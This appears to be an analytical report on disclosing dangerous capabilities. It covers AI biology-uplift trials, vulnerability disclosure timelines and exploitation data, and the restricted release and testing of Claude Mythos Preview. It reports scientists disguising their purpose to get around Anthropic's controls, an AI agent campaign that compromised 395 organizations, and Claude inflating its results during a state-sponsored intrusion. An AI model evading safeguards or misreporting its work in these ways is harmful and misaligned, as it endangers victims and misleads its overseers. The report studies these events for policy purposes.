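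The chatbots in the trial often gave wrong advice, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes, so the trial is a poor guide to what current models can do. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that a lack of laboratory experience is a weak safeguard, because the simplest forms of misuse need only basic skills. Until someone repeats the trial with newer models, that claim rests on the judgement of experienced biologists, who may find basic skills easier than a novice would.

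Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect, but their participants did no laboratory work. On three of the four question sets with expert scores, novices with AI did better than experts using only the internet, though the experts had just 15 to 30 minutes per question. Chatbots working alone often did better still, so the novices weren't getting the most out of them. The trial was only partly randomized, since ten participants alternated between working with and without AI. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

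The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published with a new model in November, examined the narrower question of whether Beam would help a novice plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus more than Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The developer found no statistically significant difference, which may support releasing Beam if Kimi K3 is already available. The developer also concluded that neither model gives novices material help. That is harder to accept, because everyone in the trial used one of the two models and no comparison group worked without AI.

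These trials suggest that by mid-2025 AI already helped beginners a lot with answering questions and writing plans, and perhaps a little with laboratory work. A threshold declaration based on written plans therefore covered only part of the problem. None of the trials measured how much AI helped trained biologists, who would be a separate threat under Lewis and colleagues' distinction between skilled and unskilled attackers.

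Trained biologists worried Anthropic more than any other users in 2026. In September the company published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers accounts it had shut down since the previous December. Volz's New York Times report on the biological cases, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, describes a scientist who wanted help with a grant application for research that would make the chikungunya virus more harmful. Anthropic could tell that a military institute would carry out the work, but not whether the aim was a weapon or a vaccine. The company published no names, countries or institutions, and in most cases didn't identify the pathogen.

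Anthropic also told Volz that its 2025 tests showed its older models could not meaningfully help with dangerous biological research, while its current ones were more capable. That fits the cautious wording of its 2025 declaration better than the alarm the declaration caused. The scientists had disguised their location and purpose to get around Anthropic's controls, so they knew that the company was looking for people like them. The report doesn't establish whether they had learned this from the company's announcements or from having their questions refused.

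## What attack data show after software flaws are disclosed

Researchers have been able to count attacks before and after a software flaw became public, because attacks on software happen constantly and security companies record them. Biological attacks are too rare for anyone to measure how publishing a dangerous finding affects them.

### How coordinated disclosure works

In coordinated disclosure, the person who finds a flaw first tells the vendor (the company or volunteers who maintain the software), then publishes the details once a patch is out or an agreed deadline has passed. The deadline puts pressure on the vendor, who might otherwise leave the flaw open for years, during which someone else might find it. Supporters of full disclosure would publish at once to put more pressure on vendors.

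Researchers who find a software flaw commonly give the vendor 90 days to fix it before they publish the details. Project Zero, Google's team of flaw hunters, has done so since 2021, with 30 more days for users to install the patch. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced on November 13 that the team was dropping the extra 30 days and would cut the deadline to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. Three days later, in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), Anthropic cut its deadline from 90 days to 30 for the most serious flaws and 45 for the rest. It did so because AI makes it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw, according to Zorz (2026) in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*.

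Suppose attackers find a given flaw at a constant rate, taking a year on average. The chance that they find it within a 90-day deadline is 1 − e^(−90/365), or 22%. If AI cuts their average to 90 days, the chance rises to 63%. Shortening the deadline to 30 days would then lower it to 28%.

But a short deadline helps only if vendors can meet it. If a patch takes 60 days to write and the finder publishes after 30, attackers have the details for a month before users can protect themselves. Vendors also told Project Zero that suddenly shortening the deadline might lead them to fix minor flaws ahead of worse ones, or to stop trying to meet deadlines. The team therefore chose to shorten its deadline in stages.

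The 30 days for installing patches had a different weakness, because the patch itself shows attackers where to look. Anyone can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what the vendor changed. This comparison used to take skill and time, but Silvanovich now considers it reasonable, though imperfect, to assume that attackers can exploit a flaw as soon as the patch appears.

### Attacks before and after publication

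In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitras (2012) identified malicious files that exploited known software flaws. They then searched about four years of download records from 11 million Windows computers running Symantec security software to find when each file first appeared. They found 18 flaws that attackers had used before anyone disclosed them, 11 of which nobody had previously recognized as zero-days.

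These attacks before disclosure lasted 312 days on average, and for 15 of the 18 flaws they reached fewer than 1,000 of the computers. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of 2 to 100,000.

The upper figure probably exaggerates the effect. Bilge and Dumitras counted downloads of malicious files for the period before disclosure, but detections by antivirus software for the period after it. Companies usually update that software to recognize an attack only once they know about the flaw, so some of the rise may come from this change in measurement. A growing number of attacks can also cause a disclosure, because the more often criminals use a flaw, the more likely someone is to notice.

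Even if attacks really did rise after disclosure, that wouldn't show that the rise came from attackers learning that the flaws existed. Bilge and Dumitras could date the first public exploit (a program that takes advantage of a flaw) for only four of the 18 flaws. In all four cases it appeared within a day of the disclosure, so attackers got a working method at almost the same time as they learned of the flaw.

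The data also leave out attacks that nobody detected. The search missed 24 zero-days that Symantec's own analysts had reported, in some cases because attackers had used them against only a few organizations. Governments and skilled criminals are probably the most likely to limit their targets this way, so the data are weakest for the attackers who can most easily do without disclosure.

Some attackers act before an expected disclosure. The attackers who broke into the security company RSA in 2011 sent the same malicious file to 15 organizations in the two weeks before the flaw it exploited became public. Bilge and Dumitras suggest that they wanted to use the file as much as possible while it still worked.

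### How patches affect attackers

Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, model an attacker who pays a fixed cost *C*₀ to build or obtain an exploit and can then try it on up to κ computers. Let *n* be the share of computers with the flaw, θ the share that users have patched, ρ the value of one successful attack, and *c* the cost of one attempt. An attack is worthwhile if

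*C*₀ < κ(ρ*n*(1 − θ) − *c*).

Disclosing that a flaw exists leads more attackers to consider using it, and disclosing how to exploit it lowers *C*₀. A patch gradually raises θ, but it may also lower *C*₀ by revealing where the flaw was.

Suppose an attacker can try 1,000 computers at negligible cost, 20% of them have the flaw, and each success is worth $10. The attack brings in at most $2,000. An attacker who would have to spend $20,000 to develop an exploit ignores the flaw, even after learning that it exists. If a researcher publishes a working exploit and the cost drops to $100, attacking remains worthwhile until users have patched 95% of the vulnerable computers. If AI instead cuts the cost of development to $1,000, learning that the flaw exists is enough to prompt an attack, which stays profitable until users have patched half of the vulnerable computers.

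To measure these effects, Arora and colleagues used 14 honeypots, decoy computers with no legitimate users, so any traffic to them was suspicious. They looked for attacks on 328 randomly chosen flaws during nine periods of about a week in 2002 and 2003. Attackers used only 44 of the flaws. The table shows the estimated change in attacks per computer per day.

| Analysis | Publishing without a patch | Publishing with a patch | Patching a flaw already public |
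|---|---|---|---|
| Average changes between periods | +0.74 | +0.25 | −0.48 |
| Regression comparing each flaw with itself | +0.11 | +0.28 | +0.17 |
| Regression that also allows for elapsed time | sharp rise, then decline | rise, then decline | about −31 |

All three analyses suggest that publishing a flaw attracts attackers, with or without a patch. Their results differ on whether patching an already public flaw reduces attacks. Arora and colleagues prefer the last analysis, which finds that it does, but a drop of 31 attacks a day is hard to reconcile with raw averages of less than one. So few flaws were attacked that one or two popular targets could have dominated the results.

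Attackers took an average of 16 days to start using a flaw published with a patch, and 40 days to start using one published without a patch. Arora and colleagues conclude that patches help attackers develop exploits. The difference could also arise because vendors patch their most popular products first and attackers prefer to target those products.

A later comparison of full and limited disclosure found that attacks began sooner and hit more targets under full disclosure. But the total number of attacks stayed about the same, according to Temple University's *MIS 9003* course notes, because the flaw also stopped being useful to attackers sooner. Counting attacks for only a few weeks after disclosure would make this shift in timing look like an increase.

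### Faster attacks in 2025 and 2026

Attackers now often exploit a flaw before a patch exists. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that the first known attack came on average 63 days after the patch in 2018, one day before it in 2024 and an estimated seven days before it in 2025.

One very early attack can skew the average. If attackers exploit nine flaws three days after the patch and one flaw 100 days before it, the average time from patch to attack is about −7 days, even though nine of the ten patches came out before the attacks. The figures also include only exploited flaws, which are a small minority of all flaws.

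AI can't explain most of this fall. Kutscher (2026) says in *M-Trends 2026*, a report by Google's incident-response business Mandiant, that breaches in 2025 were not the direct result of AI and that most successful intrusions still came from ordinary human and organizational failures.

In the first half of 2026, a smaller share of exploited flaws had been attacked by the day they were published than in 2025, but attacks after publication seem to have come sooner. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) counted 884 flaws first known to have been exploited in 2025. Attackers had exploited about 29% of these by the day of their official publication in CVE, a public catalogue of flaws, up from 23.6% in 2024. According to Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, the share fell back to 23.4% in the first half of 2026, while the median time from publication to known exploitation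 fell from 120 days to 80.

The official date is also a poor guide to when people learned of a flaw. Garrity told Infosecurity Magazine (*Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure*, 2026) that some flaws had appeared in public warnings and been exploited before they reached the catalogue. Counts of exploited flaws vary by source. For the first half of 2026, VulnCheck counted 495, while Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* counted 239 and put the American government's list at 82.

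So far, AI has increased the number of known flaws much faster than the number that attackers use. Greig (2026) reports in *Google* that monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Garrity found that catalogued flaws grew by 45% from one half-year to the next, while exploited flaws grew by only 10%. Attackers had used 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI, or 1.3%, close to the rate for all flaws. More attacks may follow, since criminals sometimes take months or years to start using a flaw.

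AI seems to help attackers more with flaws that are already public than with new ones. Google's researchers counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, and attributed the rise to attackers using known flaws faster, not to a large increase in new zero-days. *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) reports that in November Google also found an AI framework built to turn patches into exploits.

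An attack in August shows how quickly disclosed flaws can be exploited. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), an article published by a venture capital firm, describes an operator who directed several hundred AI agents at print-management software with two flaws that had been public for four days. The agents broke into their first victim in under four hours, and the campaign compromised 395 organizations, half of them schools. The agents ran on a cheap open-weight model, so no leading developer could have stopped the campaign by withholding its own model.

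Published code speeds attackers up further. The security company CrowdStrike found that attackers exploited 91% of flaws with public exploit code within 48 hours, and one within 35 minutes (Lagonsin, 2026, *Attackers weaponise public research within minutes*). That figure can't cover all flaws with public code, because VulnCheck (2026) tracked exploits for 10,480 flaws catalogued in 2025 but knew of attacks on only about 420 of that year's flaws, or 4%. CrowdStrike presumably counted only flaws that attackers eventually exploited. Some of the published code, much of it written by AI, doesn't work.

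Defenders are much slower. The credit-rating company Moody's found that organizations take a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers are known to use (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*). Many organizations therefore remain exposed long after the attack method and the patch are public.

### A flaw announced without its details

In 2008, the American security researcher Dan Kaminsky tried to announce a flaw without revealing how to exploit it. On July 8 he said he had found a serious weakness in the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates website names into the numerical addresses that computers use. Several large vendors released patches the same day. Kaminsky planned to explain the flaw at a conference on August 6, so that network operators would have about a month to install the patches. He asked other researchers not to speculate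 about the flaw in public.

Some experts suspected that he had only rediscovered an old problem. He explained the flaw privately to a few of them, and they confirmed publicly that it was serious. This made his claim more believable, but more people now knew the secret.

On July 21 the German researcher Thomas Dullien, who had not heard the details of the flaw, published a largely correct guess. A security company that knew the details then posted an explanation prematurely. It soon removed the post, but copies had already spread. Working attack code was public two days later.

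Kaminsky's secret therefore lasted 13 days instead of 29. Outsiders knew much more than that a flaw existed, though. They knew which system had it and that products from many vendors shared it, and they could examine the patches. Other researchers may also have worked out the flaw earlier and kept quiet, so replication took at most 13 days.

The delay still gave operators almost two weeks to install a patch before attackers had a public method, while full disclosure on July 8 would have given them no time. Saying nothing would also have worked badly, because operators had to know that the patch was urgent and attackers could have studied the patch anyway.

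### Patches that gave away a secret

In June 2017, Project Zero researchers told chip makers about the processor flaws known as Meltdown and Spectre. Because hardware is difficult to repair, the companies involved agreed to keep the flaws secret until January 9, 2018, well beyond the usual 90 days. Silvanovich mentions this delay as one of Project Zero's rare exceptions. The flaws became public in January 2018 after outsiders noticed the repair work.

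The developers of Linux, an operating system whose code is public, had to make a large change before that date. Outsiders noticed that the developers were rushing the change and explaining little, even though it would slow down many computers. In late December an engineer at the chip maker AMD wrote publicly that his company's processors didn't need the change, and hinted at what it protected against. On January 2 the technology news site The Register reported that the change was a response to a serious flaw in Intel's processors. The companies published the details the next day, six days early. By then a researcher in Amsterdam had reproduced one of the attacks.

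The companies had kept the secret for months while they worked in private, but it lasted only about two months once the repairs were visible. Although nobody had announced anything, outsiders inferred from the patches that a flaw existed and where to look for it. Flerov had made a similar inference in 1942, when he noticed that physics papers were missing.

No large criminal campaign based on either flaw is publicly known, even though researchers have published many demonstrations. Criminals probably had easier ways to steal data. Under the model by Arora and colleagues, publishing a method is not enough to prompt attacks if they still cost more than they bring in.

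AI agents can now find exploits from even smaller clues, whereas Dullien and the readers of the Linux code could not have delegated their search to a machine. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes the computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy, who found that his own agents could discover an exploit "just by knowing roughly what it was about", well before a patch was available. This is one person's experience with one flaw, and he had a hint about its subject, so it shows more about the value of knowing where to look than of knowing only that a flaw exists.

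### What carries over to AI capabilities

We can't use attack data to estimate how many criminals would respond to news that an AI model can find software flaws. The sharpest rises in attacks followed disclosures that usually included a method, which criminals could copy with little effort. Someone who only hears about a model's ability still has to obtain a capable model and make it work. The data are a better guide to how criminals would respond to the release of an open-weight model.

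The DNS and processor cases are closer to an ordinary capability announcement, because skilled outsiders had to work out the method. Both suggest that once experts know where to look, they may work out undisclosed details within days or weeks. Reproducing an AI capability could take even less time if a rival only has to test a model it already owns, or much longer if it has to train a new one.

Defenders are in a weaker position after a capability announcement than they were after Kaminsky's disclosure. He could tell every operator to install a particular patch, but no patch exists for a model's general ability to find flaws. A disclosure deadline also helps only if someone can use the time to make repairs. The nearest equivalent is to let defenders use the model first and patch the flaws it finds, as Anthropic did in Project Glasswing.

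Using a model for defence may also soon reveal its capabilities, even if the developer never announces them. If the developer quietly reported thousands of serious flaws, vendors would release an unusual number of patches, and outsiders might guess the cause, as they did with Linux in 2018. Attackers could study the patches at the same time.

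## From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos: what AI companies announced and what tests found

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of writing for several paragraphs. OpenAI withheld the full version because it worried that people might use it for fake news, impersonation and automated spam. It published a paper describing how the model worked, along with a much smaller version. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. OpenAI called this a staged release.

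In August, before OpenAI had released the full GPT-2 model, two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own model of the same size. They had trained it with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. The replication lag of about six months is weak evidence of the effect of the news alone, because OpenAI had already published most of the method.

When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Almost all of its evidence came from the smaller versions, and nine months is a short time for misuse to appear. Still, none of the harms OpenAI feared had become common, so the warning probably overstated the immediate danger. The slow release may also have limited those harms, and nobody can separate the two explanations.

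### A capability announced through a real attack

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese government had used Claude Code, its programming tool, to try to break into about 30 organizations, and had succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, while people made only four to six important decisions in each campaign. Claude also exaggerated its results and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its output. A real case shows a capability more convincingly than a company's own test, but only Anthropic could see most of the evidence. Some security researchers complained that it had left out the technical traces other companies would need to check whether the same group had attacked them.

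### An unreleased model

In March 2026, documents about Anthropic's unreleased model Claude Mythos leaked before the company chose to announce it. A draft blog post among them described the model as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". Rivals and criminals learned from the leak that such a model existed, but they got no method and no list of flaws. Some software companies were already using the model to check their own products, but most defenders learned of it at the same time as everyone else.

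On April 7, Anthropic officially announced that it would give Claude Mythos Preview only to a chosen group of organizations. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that the company would not release the model publicly until it had safeguards for the most dangerous abilities. Anthropic also published a 244-page system card, which, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, was its first for a model it wasn't selling to the public.

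Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 launch partners for the restricted programme of the same name, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access, so that they could scan their own software and open-source software, whose code is public. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model and donated $4 million to open-source security organizations. It also promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it learned.

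The choice of partners made the claim more believable than the credits did. Credits cost Anthropic only the computing power behind them, and a company with a weak model could promise them at little risk because few people would use them. But a company that was bluffing probably wouldn't give its model to more than 50 organizations, including Google, which builds competing models and would soon notice if this one didn't work.

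However, the partners could not discuss everything they found because their agreements contained confidentiality terms, which Anthropic said the partners had asked for. Techzine reported in May that Anthropic had loosened these terms so that partners could share findings with other companies, regulators and the press. Until then, outsiders may have heard more about the successes than the disappointments.

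### What Anthropic showed and what it withheld

Most of the technical evidence appeared in a blog post by Anthropic's own researchers. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. They described a few that maintainers had already patched:

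| Software | Age of the flaw | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security | 27 years | crash a machine from a distance |
| FreeBSD, another operating system | 17 years | take full control of a machine from a distance |
| FFmpeg, a program that processes video | 16 years | crash the program, and probably little more |

The blog post also compared Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best public model at the time. Given flaws in Firefox that Mozilla had already patched, Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. Both models were attacking a test version of the browser without its main layers of protection, so these exploits were not enough to break into a real user's computer.

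Over 99% of the flaws had no patch yet, and Anthropic withheld their details. The figure of "thousands" was partly an estimate. Security contractors had checked 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them, and Carlini and colleagues assumed the remaining reports were about as accurate. The system card gave no count of the zero-days, an omission that flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos* criticized.

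Anthropic withheld the flaws but revealed much about how it had found them. The model's ability came from general improvements in programming and reasoning, not from training specifically for this work. The search began with little more than a one-paragraph request, which many copies of the model worked on at once. A thousand attempts on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000. These details were useful to competitors and foreign agencies, as the stray details were in the hypothetical hospital case.

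Carlini and colleagues defended publishing by arguing that other developers would soon have similar models, so defenders had to start work at once. Anthropic used this familiar argument, that others would make the same discovery anyway, to justify both the warning and the risk it carried.

### How a hash commitment works

Anthropic used hash commitments so that people could later check that it had found the flaws it was keeping secret. A hash commitment lets someone withhold a document and prove, once it is released, that they already had it.

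A hash function is a calculation that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, but changing even one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the string, or to write a second file that produces the same string.

In April, Anthropic wrote documents describing some of the unpatched flaws and exploits. It ran each document through a hash function and published the resulting 56-character string. It promised to publish each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to those responsible for the software. Anyone can then run the document through the same function. If the result matches the string from April, the document existed in April and has not changed since.

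The document has to contain details that outsiders can't guess. If it contained only "flaw in" and a program's name, an attacker could try 10,000 program names in less than a second and see which one matched.

A commitment also proves nothing about a document's contents until someone reveals the document. Anthropic acknowledged that the files could have been empty. A company could publish strings for a hundred guesses and later reveal only the correct ones. Commitments therefore work best when outsiders can see how many a company has made and how many it has abandoned.

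Anthropic later set up a public ledger that meets much of this need. Anthropic says in *About this dashboard* (2026) that it never removes a hash and marks the ones it withdraws. By November 2 the ledger had 7,349 entries. But the commitment dates come from Anthropic's own records, and some are earlier than the day the hash first appeared online. In those cases, an outsider can be sure only that the document existed by the later date.

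Anthropic also grouped the hashes in the April list by the kind of software affected, such as web browsers, a smartphone's lock screen and cryptography libraries. These labels helped readers understand what the model could do, but they also showed attackers where to look, and the proof would have worked just as well without them.

### A government test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested whether Claude Mythos Preview could carry out cyberattacks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes exercises in which a model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert-level exercises, none of which any model had completed before April 2025.

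AISI had also built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to attack from start to finish, which it estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

The simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones because the model started with access to it, nobody was defending it, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

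In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. Luck could explain this improvement. In ten attempts, a model with a true success rate of 45% would succeed three times or fewer about 27% of the time, and six times or more about 26% of the time. But the newer version also completed a second simulated attack, which no earlier model had completed, in 3 of 10 attempts.

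These results support Anthropic's claim that the model could plan and carry out a long attack. They provide less evidence of its ability to find unknown flaws in real software, because AISI had built the weaknesses into its simulated networks.

### Firefox

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, supplied better evidence about real software. Its *The zero-days are numbered* announced that Firefox 150 fixed 271 flaws Mozilla had found with an early version of Mythos Preview. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* later reported that 180 of the flaws were high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low.

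A high rating means that ordinary behaviour, such as visiting a web page, could trigger the flaw, not that anyone has a working attack. Mozilla usually doesn't test whether a flaw can be exploited, because it would rather spend the time finding and fixing more flaws. Attackers would also generally need to combine several flaws, since Firefox runs each website in a sandbox, a sealed-off process with limited access to the rest of the computer.

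Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Of these, 271 were found with Mythos Preview and fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla's staff found another 111, about a third of them also with Mythos Preview, and outsiders reported the other 41. The model therefore accounted for roughly 308 of the 423, or 73%.

Some of this increase would probably have happened without Mythos Preview. Mozilla was already fixing 60 to 70 flaws a month in February and March, while it was building an automated search system around Opus 4.6. It then put the new model into that system and searched more of the browser. The monthly totals don't separate the effect of the better model from the effects of the better system and more searching.

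Mozilla considered Mythos Preview as capable as the world's best security researchers, but had not seen it find any flaw that such a researcher couldn't have found. So the model seems to have made expert work much cheaper without doing anything that experts could not.

### Could smaller models have found the same flaws?

Two companies that sell AI security services argued that Anthropic had exaggerated how special its model was. For *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort of AISLE showed eight small or cheap models the faulty part of FreeBSD. All eight, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens (fragments of words), recognized the flaw. Only one fully explained the subtler flaw in OpenBSD.

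A reader then gave one of these models the repaired FreeBSD code, and it still reported a flaw. Fort repeated this test with six models, three times each. They found the flaw in the original code every time but also reported one in the repaired code in 12 of the 18 runs.

A model that often reports flaws in sound code is hard to use. At that error rate, searching 1,000 sound pieces of code and one faulty piece would produce about 667 false alarms and one real discovery. The true number of false alarms may be lower, because ordinary code probably looks less suspicious than newly repaired code. Someone still has to check every alarm, which is why AISLE argues that the system around a model matters more than the model. A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, objects that the models also had detailed hints about what to look for.

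Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* describes a harder test, in which researchers chose a file from each of five programs and let GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 decide how to divide up and search each file.

| Software | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| FreeBSD | found in 3 of 3 runs | found in 3 of 3 runs |
| Botan, a cryptography library | found in 3 of 3 runs | found in 3 of 3 runs |
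| OpenBSD | found in 3 of 3 runs | found in 0 of 3 runs |
| FFmpeg | partial result | partial result |
| wolfSSL, another cryptography library | partial result | partial result |

Scanning a file cost less than $30. The researchers did not try to reproduce the full FreeBSD attack that Anthropic had described, so their test compares only the ability to find flaws.

In both studies, Anthropic had told the researchers where to look, so they didn't have to search through thousands of files, most of which contain nothing interesting. The experiments therefore don't show whether the older models would have found the same flaws on their own. They do show that once people knew which file contained a flaw, they could often find it with a model that anyone could buy, so Anthropic had good reason to keep the other 99% of its list secret.

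### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Much of the argument about Mythos Preview confused the ability to find a flaw with the ability to turn it into a working attack. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* reviewed the public evidence on each.

Epoch AI combined about 15 tests of exploit capabilities into one scale. On that scale, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. Some sceptics had seen a much smaller gap between it and other recent models, partly because their comparisons used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview. Several older tests had also become too easy to show differences between the best models.

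The evidence was weaker for finding flaws. Epoch AI counted the high- and critical-severity flaws published for 21 organizations. The count was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But the organizations were also spending far more on searching, partly with Anthropic's credits. If an older model finds one flaw for every $1,000, a company that raises its spending from $100,000 to $300,000 will find three times as many flaws without a new model.

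A result from curl, a widely used and carefully checked tool for transferring data, suggests a smaller gain. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and reported four others that turned out not to be flaws. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview worked better than the several AI tools already used on curl. However, curl is only one program, and it had fewer flaws left to find than most.

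Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's main advantages in this work were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws were serious. Those advantages may matter a lot when people have to check every report. A fair comparison would give Mythos Preview and an earlier model the same code and budget, and count the flaws that independent experts confirmed.

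Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explained in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview largely because it could combine flaws into complete attacks. Outside tests support Anthropic's announcement on this ability, but they give less support to the impression that only Mythos Preview could have found the flaws.

### What Project Glasswing fixed

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that by June the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Outsiders can't check the flaw count because much of the partners' code is private. Anthropic also announced that it was admitting about 150 more organizations.

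Anthropic publishes more about its own search of open-source software, for which it uses Mythos Preview and other Claude models. The table compares the figures it gave on May 22 with those Anthropic (2026) gave on November 2.

| Stage | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 1,726 | 6,009 |
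| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The outside firms confirmed 94% of the findings they had checked by November. This supports Anthropic's claim in April that it had found thousands of real flaws, although the confirmed flaws include less serious ones and some that other Claude models found. The 94% figure excludes 3,225 reports that Anthropic sent directly to maintainers without an outside check.

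Maintainers fixed flaws much more slowly than Claude found them, and only 12% of the reported flaws had a patch. Between the two dates, maintainers received about 21 reports and released about three patches a day. At that pace, the 4,458 unpatched flaws would take nearly four years to fix, even if Claude found no more. Some of the reports will prove mistaken or describe flaws too minor to repair, and Anthropic may not know of every patch. The company also lowered several totals in November, after discovering that many of its reports described the same flaws.

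Many of these maintainers are volunteers, and finding flaws faster doesn't give them more time for repairs. Anthropic also held back some confirmed flaws because it lacked the capacity to report them. Finding flaws was therefore no longer the slowest step in securing open-source software, and giving more organizations access to the model would not solve the problem unless they also helped write patches.

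### From restricted access to general release

On June 9, nine weeks after the April announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, for general use. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic had said in April that it did not plan to release Mythos Preview itself but eventually wanted the public to be able to use models of that class safely.

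The company released Claude Mythos 5 at the same time. Epoch AI described it as only modestly better than Mythos Preview at hacking. On one test that requires a complete attack, Mythos 5 succeeded 36.7% of the time and Mythos Preview 29.2%.

In October, Anthropic moved the Glasswing members into a larger programme with three levels of access. Security professionals can apply for the level that suits their work, and those who qualify get fewer automatic refusals. Anthropic was now restricting who could use a powerful model with fewer safeguards, rather than who could use it at all.

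The nine-week head start was shorter than the median time Moody's found organizations take to patch flaws that attackers are known to use, and most of the flaws Anthropic had reported by late May had no patch. When Fable 5 came out, the safety of unpatched software depended largely on how well Fable 5's safeguards recognized attackers and how soon attackers could get a similar model elsewhere.

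## How rival companies and intruders responded to Mythos

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, Logan Graham, who leads the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, told Axios that other companies would release similar models in six to 18 months. About two weeks later, OpenAI released a model that came close to Mythos on some tests.

The table lists the main rival models and who supplied the evidence for each. CyberGym tests how well a model finds flaws, and ExploitBench tests how far it can get in turning a known flaw into an attack.

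| Announced | Model | Days since April 7 | Evidence | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 14 | OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Cyber | 7 | an existing model tuned for security work | the company |
| about April 23 | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 16 | finished AISI's 32-step attack in 2 of 10 attempts (Mythos Preview: 3 of 10) | the British government |
| June 16 | Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | 70 | about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, from February | the British and American governments |
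| June 22 | OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, updated | 76 | 85.6% on CyberGym (Mythos 5: 83.8%) | the companies |
| July 16 | Moonshot's Kimi K3 | 100 | finished the 32-step attack in 1 of 10 attempts | the British and American governments |
| August 14 | Z.ai's GLM-5.3 | 129 | 84.5% on CyberGym, 54.4% on ExploitBench (Mythos 5: 83.8% and 78.0%) | the company |

### How close the rivals came

OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) describes GPT-5.4-Cyber as a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer security requests and can analyse a compiled program without its source code. OpenAI didn't present it as a match for Mythos Preview, so the seven days show how quickly OpenAI could launch a product but are little evidence of how quickly it could match a new capability.

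GPT-5.5 is a better candidate. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* reported that GPT-5.5 completed the simulated attack on a company network almost as often as Mythos Preview and did better on shorter hacking exercises. In a later round of AISI testing, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and the newer version of Mythos Preview in 6, but ten attempts are too few to rank the two with confidence.

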